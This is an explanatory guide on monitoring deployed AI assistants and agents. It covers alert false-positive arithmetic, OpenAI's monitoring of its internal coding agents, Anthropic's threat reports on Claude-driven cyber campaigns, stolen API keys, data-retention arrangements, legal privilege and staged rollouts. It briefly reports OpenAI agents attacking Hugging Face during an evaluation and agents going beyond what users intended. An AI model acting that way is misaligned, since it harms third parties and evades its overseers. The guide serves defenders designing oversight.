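The customer organisation knows which lawyers work on which matters, which security tester has a client's written consent, and which systems an agent had any reason to access. It can also compare the assistant's log with other records, such as the document store's list of opened files. But it sees only its own staff's use of the assistant, and only if it turned on logging before the trouble started.

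An organization that deploys an assistant can use simpler alerts than the assistant's provider. A software team could set an alert for whenever an agent uses a credential nobody gave it, changes a live system or connects to an unfamiliar address. A law firm could set one for when the assistant opens documents from a matter the user doesn't work on. These rules compare an action with a list, so nobody has to judge intentions, and the team can test each rule by breaking it on purpose. The agent should not be able to edit the log of its actions or access the backups.

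If the provider has agreed to zero data retention, the product company between the provider and the firm may hold the only stored record of what users asked. A firm should ask which company, if any, searches those records for misuse, because each may assume that another does.

### Ten misused sessions in a million

Harm may be far rarer among a provider's sessions than in the earlier example of a coding agent, where one action in a thousand was harmful. Suppose that users misuse ten of a provider's million sessions. The provider's filter misses 10% of the misused sessions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second review of every flagged session identifies 90% of the misused ones and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones.

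| Stage | Misused sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the filter | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Still flagged after the second review | About 8 | About 10 |

Only one in 112 of the filter's alerts is real misuse. After the second review, nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, but a provider that closed every remaining account would still be wrong more often than right. The two steps together miss about two of the ten misused sessions. If only one session in the million were misused, the same system would still flag ten harmless sessions and, on average, less than one misused one. Providers should measure the second review's 1% false-positive rate on sessions the filter has already flagged, because those resemble misuse and are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

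The number of staff depends mainly on who does the second review. If people do it and each alert takes 15 minutes, a provider that handles a million sessions a day has about 250 hours of review a day, which would take about 32 people working full time. If a model does it, people read only the 18 remaining cases. At an hour each, that is work for two or three people, who have time to read carefully, but nobody looks at the one real case in ten that the model wrongly dismisses.

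A commitment to review alerts within 30 minutes also requires a reviewer on duty around the clock, which takes more than four full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Few law firms can afford that for one product. The others can let software suspend the riskiest kinds of activity automatically and leave the remaining alerts until morning.

Ten wrongful cases a day against innocent users would come to more than 3,600 a year. At the same rates, a firm whose 500 lawyers each hold 1,000 sessions a year could expect about 500 alerts from the filter, five of which would wrongly survive the second review. Several flags on a criminal defence lawyer's account may all come from the same kind of ordinary question, so they are weaker evidence of misuse than flags from unrelated sources.

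Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* describes a security researcher, known as log4j, who said OpenAI had disabled his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after he published posts about gaining administrator control of a Samsung television. He denied having used OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws. By 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed what activity led to the flag, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a false alarm. The big providers accept appeals but have published no common deadline for answering them. Lawyers can't rely on an appeal to restore an account lost the day before a filing, so they should keep their drafts somewhere other than the assistant's history.

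### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from monitoring the coding agents its staff use. Over five months, the monitoring system examined tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

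Reviewing the alerts took little work, since a thousand in five months is about seven a day. Fewer than one run in 10,000 raised an alert, so even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that level would have been below 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the example above. These figures are much less useful for estimating the miss rate.

Monitoring missed under 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. If the share of runs missed was similar, up to 10,000 in every ten million went unwatched. Those runs are also not a random sample, since an agent in an unusual setup may behave unusually.

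A lack of top-level alerts could mean that no agent did anything that serious, or that the monitor missed it. Suppose five such events had occurred. A monitor that misses 10% of such events would miss all five about once in 100,000 times, so the lack of alerts would be excellent evidence that they never happened. A monitor that misses half would miss all five about 3% of the time. One that misses 90% would miss all five 59% of the time, so the lack of alerts would mean very little.

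The alert counts don't show which of these monitors OpenAI had, because the miss rate can't be calculated from them. In one published check, the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently. That is reassuring about behaviour an employee would notice, but employees are unlikely to report the events that are hardest to see. Planting violations would be a better test. If the monitor caught all 50 planted violations, its miss rate for similar cases would probably be below 6%. Without such a test, a software team that sees no alerts from its own monitor should first check that the monitor works, for example by having an agent read a forbidden file.

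The zero also applied only to the agents OpenAI was monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. It has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol models. On 7 August it extended this to all internal use of Astra with tools. When Astra went on sale in September, OpenAI added similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

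According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also less reliable to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run the model) for the work it covers, though the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the total overhead. Monitoring a quarter of its compute would add 5% to the total, and monitoring all of it would add 20%.

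In August, a spokesperson told *The Register* that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. OpenAI later began monitoring customers' use of Astra. It says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost", and the August statement doesn't establish who pays for it.

A provider could save money by checking only a sample of sessions, which is a reasonable way to find long campaigns but a poor way to find agents that go wrong once. If it checks one session in ten at random, it has an 88% chance of examining at least one session from an attacker who needs twenty, but only a 10% chance of examining the single session in which an agent deletes a client's records. A customer organisation has no reason to sample when it applies simple rules about forbidden files or credentials, because they cost so little to run.

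### How providers noticed real campaigns

Of the threat reports that providers publish about misuse they have found, Anthropic's November 2025 report gives the most detail on timing. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second.

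Each step looked legitimate on its own, but the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations where appropriate. It told the public in mid-November (Fortune, 2025), about two months after detection. It has not published a start date, so the time between the first attack and the first alert, the delay that mattered most to the victims, is unknown.

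In a larger case in the September 2026 report, Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations, from retailers and hospitals to government agencies. They took student data from an education technology company, entered a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It did not say what alerted it or when the operation began, but it reported that one automated process had found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, so the operation must have lasted at least that long.

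Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) dates the report to 10 September. The report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public learned of them between ten days and nine months later. The table compares five operations from Anthropic's two reports.

| Operation | How Anthropic learned of it | Known delay |
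|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Its own detection, after sustained activity | Start unknown; ten days to investigate and ban; two months to disclosure |
| Intrusions aimed at about 50 organisations | Not published | The operation lasted at least a month |
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Its own detection; no details published | Attackers used one stolen customer key for about three weeks |
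| Attacks on European political parties and media by one activist | Not published | The attacker used stolen keys for a month |
| Russian propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from an outside research project | Not published |

Monitoring found misuse in these cases, but some of it had been running for weeks. The cases can't be used to estimate what share of misuse Anthropic finds, because a threat report can only include operations that somebody noticed. Anthropic also chose them for being notable or new, so the delays may not be typical. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, or about 16 a week, but this count also leaves out any misuse it missed.

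### Checking a provider's account

Only the provider has the logs that would confirm how long an operation lasted and what triggered the alert. But if it publishes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file names, outside defenders can search their own systems for them to check whether the attacks happened.

When Anthropic reported an AI-run cyber espionage campaign in November 2025, it published no indicators of compromise. According to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, defenders therefore could not determine whether they had also been victims. One security consultant, quoted by The Stack, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) describes researchers who thought the account was exaggerated or even "made up". Without such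 evidence, readers have to rely on a company that benefits when people believe its models are powerful and its detection works, though the missing evidence doesn't show that the report is false.

The 2026 report is easier to check. It lists indicators for several operations, and Anthropic points to a July Microsoft report on the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic had traced to a Russian espionage group. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attacks but does not confirm how the group used Claude or how quickly Anthropic noticed.

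Outside researchers also find misuse. *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the security company Straiker found a criminal group using AI agents against more than 400 institutions in Latin America. Straiker gave its research to Anthropic, which has blocked the group, and to SpaceX, which makes Grok and was still working on it. The group had also used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so no single provider could see the whole campaign. Straiker sells security services and has its own reasons to publicise threats, but it is not one of the companies whose monitoring was in question.

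Threat reports would be more useful if providers gave the dates of the first known misuse, the first alert, the first ban and the end of the activity for each case. They could round the dates to the week to protect their methods. Readers could then see whether detection is getting faster, which they can't learn from a count of banned accounts.

### Noticing stolen keys and logins

Some of the misuse in these reports was carried out with API keys stolen from honest customers. An API key is the credential a program uses to connect to an AI model, and it also determines who pays. A thief who has the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the provider's records list the customer as the user. Anthropic says the keys in its cases came from customers' systems and that the attackers never compromised its own systems.

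Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises findings by Google's threat researchers and its incident response company, Mandiant. In one case, a thief supplying a service that resells AI access made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is about 17 calls a second and $2,000 a minute. At that rate, a $5,000 daily cap on the key would have stopped the thief in under three minutes.

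A cap works less well against a thief who uses little. The attackers who used one stolen key for three weeks may have cost its owner much less per hour. To notice this kind of theft, the customer has to know what normal use looks like, which is easier if every program has its own key. A key used only to summarise leases should not suddenly be used to write network scanning software, and it should not work from an address outside the firm's cloud account. If keys had expired every week, the three-week theft would have lasted a week at most, as long as the thief couldn't get the replacement key.

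Customers and providers notice different signs. The customer knows its own programs and addresses, and gets the bill. The provider can see when several customers' keys are suddenly being used for the same unusual work. It should then contact each customer before closing the account, since the customer may be the victim. The customer should replace the key and also check for other ways in, because Google and Mandiant found that some intruders had created extra accounts to keep their access.

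The firm should monitor people's logins in a similar way. If an associate's account opens sessions from two countries within an hour, or runs all night during her holiday, the firm should suspend the session and call her. If the provider has already flagged the account for misuse, the firm's log of devices and addresses may be the only evidence that someone else was using it.

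## Monitoring confidential client work and source code

A provider has to compare sessions from different days to notice a stolen key or a slow attack, so somebody has to store those sessions. Law firms and many software companies would prefer that nobody store them, because they have promised clients that only certain people will see the work. The simplest way to keep that promise is to use a provider that stores nothing.

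Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can filter each request but has no stored data to search for patterns. The two big providers agree that filtering alone can miss serious misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safeguards for ZDR customers assess each interaction separately, and that some serious risks appear only when several interactions are reviewed together.

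ZDR also covers less than its name suggests. Anthropic's version does not cover usage metrics that an administrator has switched on, or anything a third-party website receives during a web search. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026), OpenAI grants ZDR only with prior approval and does not support it for every feature. OpenAI also reserves the right to declare particular models ineligible. ZDR and OpenAI's other privacy controls make an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company has to report. A firm with a ZDR contract should therefore list the features its staff use and check that ZDR covers each one. The contract also does not cover copies that the firm or its product company keeps.

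### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most capable models at the time, be stored for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that nothing changed for consumer accounts, whose conversations the company already stored. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Covered Models* added that they could keep ZDR for older models, but not in any workspace (a separately configured part of an account) with access to the new ones.

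Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, such as after an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The data is deleted after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon stores the text, does not share it with Anthropic, and may have its own staff review what its classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

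The case for storing data is sound, but the case for storing it for 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues only for a "meaningful period of time". Of the operations in Anthropic's threat reports, one ran for three weeks on a stolen key, one for a month and another for at least a month. A 30-day store would hold all of the first but lose the beginning of any operation that ran much longer than 30 days. The remaining data may still be enough to raise an alert, but investigators would have trouble finding out how the attack began.

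Customers objected, as Anthropic had expected. In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the policy, and that it could hurt the business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead announced on 19 August that it would keep offering ZDR on its frontier models. Axios contrasted the two companies' approaches in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

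The customers' reasons were mostly practical. A company that lets a new vendor store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Many must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal material or unpublished financial information, and their own staff already have the training and clearance. According to Help Net Security, the customers accepted review but objected to who was doing it.

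On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a design that leaves the stored data with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November, so for nearly twelve weeks those customers could use the models without the stored data that Anthropic had called necessary in June. Some of the misuse Anthropic had cited as its reason for storing data involved keys stolen from similar companies. Perhaps Anthropic judged that large customers with their own security teams could manage for a few months. Still, the episode shows that commercial pressure can lead a company to relax a safeguard that a competitor doesn't impose.

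### How customer-held monitoring works

Suppose a law firm has built its own research tool on Claude and enrolled it in EFS. An associate's question still goes to the model, and the real-time classifiers still check it. The system writes an encrypted record of the exchange to a storage account that the firm rents from Amazon or Google, then promptly deletes its temporary copies. The firm holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and the answer.

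Software then scans the stored records for patterns across requests, such as signs of a cyberattack, a leaked credential or an agent going beyond what its user intended. Who runs the software depends on where the firm bought Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that on Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

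If the scan finds something, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the alert contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The firm's security team collects the alert, investigates and reports back. On Anthropic's own platform, the team has seven calendar days to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert and some monitoring metadata, but not the transcript text.

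Published accounts seem to conflict on whether a customer's staff can read flagged conversations. Abdullahi describes the customer's team reviewing the flagged transcripts, whereas Exame, drawing on Anthropic's documentation, reports that customer staff cannot read the stored safety records directly. Both can be right if the team uses the ID numbers to find the conversations in its own log. In that case, a firm that keeps no readable log could receive an alert about a serious problem and be unable to see what happened. Before enrolling, it should ask Anthropic to walk it through one test alert from start to finish.

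The timing of the scans is also unclear. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans. That could mean each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic, and "occasional" does not specify how often the scans run. Anthropic's September announcement mentions a "rolling window" of traffic but not its length. A customer should get the scan interval and the window length in writing, because a long interval can delay alerts and a short window can miss slow attacks.

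The beta covers only requests that a program sends through Anthropic's Messages API, its basic interface for prompts and answers. It excludes documents uploaded through the separate Files API, the results of large jobs run in batches, sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents and workspaces set up for American health data. If a firm enrolled in EFS, uploaded 200 leases and summarised them overnight as a batch, most of the job could fall outside the beta. Anthropic said in September that it would also support Claude Enterprise, the version staff use in a chat window, but this was not among the platforms listed at the beta's launch.

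Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, though the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and writing the data. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that filling in the application form does not guarantee access. The design suits organisations with their own security staff, as might be expected given that the more than 100 organisations that advised on it included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. In early November, Amazon's documentation stated that the temporary return to ZDR for Bedrock customers would end on 31 December 2026, after which Amazon would again keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

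Even if the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider's machines can still access the text, because the model has to process a prompt to answer it and the scanner has to decrypt a record to examine it. The customer therefore relies on Anthropic's software to do only what the company has promised, although the customer's audit log would help it notice unexpected access.

### OpenAI's route

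OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, is similar. For ZDR customers, the stored content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they raise an alert, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity.

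The two companies differ more in who decides what happens next. Anthropic asks the customer to investigate and respond. OpenAI says it can use the signal to decide whether to act against an account, and the customer can then appeal and choose to share the relevant text. That could be awkward for a criminal defence practice, which might have to reveal a client's affairs to show that its questions were legitimate. OpenAI may also have to judge a case knowing only that it was, say, a severe cyber alert.

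According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), the rollout began in September. Until then, a campaign run through a ZDR customer would have faced only OpenAI's checks on individual interactions. OpenAI accepted that gap for longer than Anthropic did, and avoided the customers' complaints. Neither company's announcement includes an estimate of how much misuse its single-request filters miss, so a buyer can't tell how much the gap mattered.

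On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of private inference with a small group of companies. Even under ZDR, a prompt sits in the provider's computers while the model works on it, and a person with enough access could in principle copy it. Private inference uses confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware isolated from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. Before sending anything, a customer's software can use remote attestation to request cryptographic proof of which program is running inside the hardware. Apple handles Siri requests in the cloud in a similar way.

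IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the system's technical design, customers, launch date or price. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that users of such systems must still trust the hardware maker, the network operators and the abuse monitoring, so the protection falls short of end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

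Misuse checks can in principle run inside the protected hardware alongside the model. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that this kind of infrastructure can improve both safety and privacy, because safety never required staff to see the data. That is right about detection, which software can do, but less convincing about deciding whether a flagged request came from a thief or a tester. Somebody still has to make that decision, and the provider's reviewers would no longer have the text.

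### What privilege and work product protect

Law firms also have to worry that an opponent might get hold of stored text. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality forbids her to reveal what she learns about a client, but protection against court-ordered disclosure comes from two other legal rules.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Sharing those communications with an outsider usually waives the privilege, unless the outsider is helping the lawyer give the advice. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who was helping a lawyer understand a client's finances.

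The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares because of a current or expected lawsuit. This protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because showing the material to an outsider usually does not waive it unless the outsider is the opponent or is likely to pass the material on to the opponent. But an opponent with a strong enough need can sometimes obtain the facts in the material, and the doctrine does not cover work unconnected with litigation.

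Attorney-client privilege is often the only protection for a memo on negotiating the purchase of a company, while a memo on trial strategy may also have work-product protection.

### The first court decisions on AI

*United States v. Heppner*, decided by a federal court in New York in February 2026, was the first decision of this kind to attract wide attention. A criminal defendant had used a consumer AI account without involving his lawyers, and the court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the material. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work*, the court based its decision on the consumer account's privacy terms and the fact that no lawyer had directed the work.

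Anthropic's guide lists four decisions that went the other way: *Warner v. Gilbarco* in a Michigan federal court, *Morgan v. V2X* in a Colorado federal court, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* in the Texas Business Court, and *Assini v. Hayward* in a New York trial court. Each held that AI-assisted preparation for litigation was protected work product, and that putting information into an AI tool did not by itself waive the protection. Some of the people involved were representing themselves. The court in *Warner* emphasised that showing work to an opponent can waive protection, while showing it to someone who has to keep it confidential typically doesn't.

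*Heppner* does not necessarily contradict these decisions. A court could protect a lawyer's trial preparation in a business account but not what a defendant typed into a consumer one. But the difference is harder to explain where the user had no lawyer, because *Heppner* counted the lack of a lawyer's direction against the defendant. Later courts will have to decide whether the account's terms or the lawyer's involvement matters more.

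Anthropic sells to law firms, and it chose and summarised these cases. It also goes further than they do in concluding that disclosure to a vendor bound to confidentiality waives neither protection. The four decisions, as Anthropic describes them, are about work product. For the privilege, Anthropic relies on a comparison with translators and document-review companies, and on its reading that *Heppner* left open whether the privilege covers an enterprise tool used at a lawyer's direction. The comparison is reasonable, but on that reading *Heppner* did not decide the question. A firm should therefore be more confident that a draft brief stays protected than that the memo on buying a company does.

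None of the decisions came from an appeals court, and the guide describes the law as of June 2026. Before relying on any of them, a lawyer should read the decision itself and check for later rulings.

*Morgan* is most relevant to storage. The court approved a protective order (a court order limiting how the parties may use each other's documents) that let parties upload confidential information to an AI tool. The provider had to be bound by contract not to train on the information, and not to keep or disclose more than it needed to provide the service. Storing data for 30 days to detect misuse may or may not meet that test. A provider could say that it cannot safely offer the model without this storage. An opponent could reply that the same provider gave other customers zero data retention on the same model for months. It would be unwise for a firm bound by such an order to risk violating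 it, but the firm can ask the other side to agree in writing that storage for safety checks is allowed.

*Heppner* also gives lawyers a reason to warn clients at the first meeting that asking a consumer chatbot whether they have a defence may create evidence for the prosecution.

### Choosing a vendor and asking the client

Bar regulators worried about email and cloud storage when lawyers first used them, but eventually allowed both, provided that lawyers took reasonable care in choosing and supervising vendors. Anthropic argues in its guide that generative AI is following the same course, citing the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 and opinions from Florida, Pennsylvania, Texas and elsewhere that apply existing duties without prohibiting AI. Anthropic benefits if lawyers believe this, but it is a fair description of the ABA's opinion, which sets conditions on using AI and does not ban it.

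At a minimum, reasonable care means finding out, for the particular product, whether anyone trains models on the firm's data, how long each company that handles the text keeps it, who can read it and what triggers that access, and how soon the vendor will report a breach. The firm should ask again whenever the vendor changes models. A firm that approved Claude under zero data retention (ZDR) in May could have found in June that the newest model came on different terms.

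Formal Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts information about the client's case into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a boilerplate clause in the engagement letter does not count as consent. Business accounts that rule out training avoid the main reason for that requirement. But a client that accepts software reading its files might still object to the provider's employees reading them, so the firm should tell clients when the arrangement allows human review. For example, it could write: "The AI company keeps our requests for 30 days, and its safety staff may read any that its software flags." A client with a secret merger under way may well refuse, and it is better for the firm to learn that before the work starts.

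### Four arrangements compared

Stored text can reach a court even when its writers have nothing to do with the case. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Zero data retention (ZDR) protects against this better than any promise about who may read the text, because the provider has no stored text to hand over.

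Customer-held monitoring moves the disclosure risk to the customer. Under plain ZDR, the only copies are those the customer chose to save. EFS adds a 30-day record of every covered request in an account the customer controls, and a party to a lawsuit can generally be ordered to produce relevant material under its control. Privilege would still apply, but someone would have to review the records to claim it, which is difficult if the firm's staff cannot read the format. The customer may also have to stop automatic deletion once it expects a lawsuit. Courts have had little time to consider such records, so before the first demand arrives, a firm should decide with its counsel how to respond.

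| Arrangement | What it can detect | Who can read the text | What a court could demand | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention, usually 30 days | Harmful single requests, and patterns across sessions, accounts and customers | A few reviewers at the provider or cloud company, mainly for flagged content | The provider's stored text, plus the customer's own copies | The provider |
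| Zero data retention | Harmful single requests as they pass | Nobody at the provider after processing, apart from legal exceptions | The customer's own copies | The provider filters; the customer looks for patterns itself, if anyone does |
| Customer-held monitoring | Harmful single requests, and patterns within one customer's use; patterns across customers only as far as alerts reveal them | Software; the customer's reviewers, through their own logs | The customer's own copies and its stored safety records | The provider or cloud company scans; the customer investigates |
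| Private inference (in testing) | Whatever checks run inside the protected hardware | By design, nobody at the provider, even during processing | The customer's own copies | The provider builds it; the customer verifies the hardware's proof and investigates |

A compromise between the first two rows is to keep only the traffic that a classifier flags. Amazon does this for up to 30 days with most OpenAI models on Bedrock, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. Keeping only flagged traffic leaves far less text in storage, but it does little against an attack made up of steps that each look harmless, because the classifier is unlikely to flag them and Amazon then doesn't keep them.

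### A law firm's choice

Suppose a firm of 200 lawyers runs its own research tool on Claude, and three teams use it. One is preparing a trade-secret lawsuit under a protective order like the one in *Morgan*. Another is advising on a secret acquisition. The third is writing a training course for new associates from published court opinions.

The training course contains nothing confidential, so it can use the strongest model with ordinary 30-day storage. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* shows how an administrator can turn on storage for one workspace while the others keep ZDR. The firm should give this workspace its own API keys and no connection to client files, because otherwise someone may use it for a client's question.

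Work on the lawsuit should stay in a zero-data-retention (ZDR) workspace, using a model that allows ZDR, unless the other side agrees to let data be stored for safety monitoring. This means accepting a less capable model, so the lawyers may spend longer correcting first drafts, but that is better than a dispute over whether the firm has breached a court order.

The acquisition is the hardest of the three because it has no work-product protection and a leak could move a share price. If the firm can get EFS, customer-held monitoring lets the team use the best model while the firm keeps the text. Otherwise, the team should use ZDR. In either case, the team should avoid batch jobs and file uploads until the firm has checked how the provider stores them.

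Reviewing alerts should not take much of the firm's time. At the rates in the earlier example, 200 lawyers with 1,000 sessions each would produce about two false alerts a year that survive the second review. Those rates are invented, and EFS's real rates may be much higher. Even with two a year, the firm still needs a named person who will see each alert within seven days, even during holidays, and read the transcript. If that person also works on cases, she could end up reading a file that an information barrier is meant to keep from her. The staff who check new clients for conflicts of interest are a better choice, since they already handle information that the rest of the firm may not see.

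Many firms won't have this choice because they buy a finished product from a company such as Harvey. The provider's customer is then the product company, which would hold the records and receive the alerts unless its contract provides otherwise. The firm should ask who reviews alerts about its lawyers and when the firm would hear about them. Anthropic says it is working on support for products that serve eligible customers.

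### A software company's choice

A hypothetical company with 40 developers makes appointment software for clinics. Its source code is valuable, but the company owns it and can decide who may store it. Attorney-client privilege is barely relevant. The company's main worries are a stolen API key, an agent that exceeds its instructions, and patient records ending up in a prompt.

Monitoring helps with the first two, but the company has nobody on duty at night to do it. Standard retention is the better choice for most of its code, because the provider's systems search the stored sessions and the provider's staff review the flagged ones. A company with no security team gains little from holding its own encrypted logs and receiving alerts that nobody opens. Standard retention is in Anthropic's interest as well as the company's. The company should still set spending caps and its own rules about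 credentials, since a provider may take weeks to notice a careful thief.

The company should keep all patient records out of the assistant by giving agents invented test data instead. The EFS beta excludes workspaces set up for health data, so it would not solve this problem. If a clinic's contract forbids outside storage of the code written for it, the developers can do that work in a separate zero data retention (ZDR) workspace. They have to launch Claude Code from that workspace, because it follows the settings of the workspace it runs in. Customer-held monitoring will make more sense once the company has a security team.

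### Will customers act on alerts about their own staff?

When a provider reviews an alert, the reviewer has no personal stake in the person who triggered it. When the customer runs the monitoring, the reviewer may work in the same office as that person. The EFS beta is too new to have a track record, so the best guide is the harm each kind of alert would do to the customer.

Customers have reason to act quickly on stolen keys, because they pay for the thief's use, and to stop an agent that is damaging their own systems. They may take less interest in an agent that is probing someone else's systems, because someone else bears the damage and investigating could create evidence that the customer is liable.

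Alerts about staff are harder to act on. A firm will probably remove a contractor who triggers an alert. But if the alert concerns a partner who brings in a fifth of the firm's revenue, the firm's easiest reply is that the work was authorised, and the provider can't check that without seeing the text. Few firms in the 8am survey enforced even a basic AI policy, which is discouraging. Banks have more practice at monitoring staff because regulators already expect them to watch for insider threats.

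In the worst case, the customer is the one committing the abuse. The studio whose dating apps deceived 25,000 people was a business, and it was unlikely to report itself. Eligibility checks should keep most such companies out of EFS, and Anthropic still learns that an alert exists. But a provider that cannot read the conversation would have to act on the alert's category and the customer's history of alerts, and could easily shut down an honest security company by mistake.

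Providers can make customers more likely to respond to alerts by setting consequences for silence. Amazon already asks customers about suspected violations on Bedrock and may suspend those that do not reply. A customer could still dismiss every alert without consequence, so a provider could also treat repeated alerts of the same kind as a reason to doubt earlier explanations. It could then ask for an outside reviewer whom both sides trust, such as a law firm bound to confidentiality.

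A law firm should send each alert to two people, at least one of them outside the practice group concerned, and record what they decide and why. They can usually answer the provider in one line, such as "authorised work" or "account suspended", because the lawyers still owe the client confidentiality. The firm should also decide in advance who handles an alert about the managing partner.

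## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

The main reason to release a new assistant in stages is that faults are easier to fix while few people depend on it. Someone still has to decide at each stage whether to continue, and a stop rule written before the release sets out what would halt or reverse the rollout.

Releasing an assistant to a few users first limits how many people a fault can harm. It is much less reliable at revealing rare faults, so a pilot without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

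### The provider's stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment to staff for practical work, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During internal deployment, according to IT之家, staff can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's own systems, so conditions are much closer to a customer's than in a laboratory test.

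A provider can divide external release into more stages, as in the table below. The groups follow common practice, but the durations and stop rules are suggestions.

| Stage | Who uses the model | How long | What the provider measures | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Some staff, then all | Four weeks or more, and longer for models that work unattended for days | Steps outside the user's instructions, per 1,000 sessions | Any unauthorised action that reaches outside the company: pause the same day |
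| Vetted partners | 20 to 200 organisations that agree to report faults | Two to four weeks | Faults that partners report; honest work that filters block | One confirmed serious harm, or a serious fault still unexplained after two days: hold |
| Small share of users | 1% of accounts, then 10%, picked at random | One to two weeks each | Flagged sessions, complaints and undone actions, compared with accounts on the old model | Serious harm clearly more frequent than on the old model: return everyone to it |
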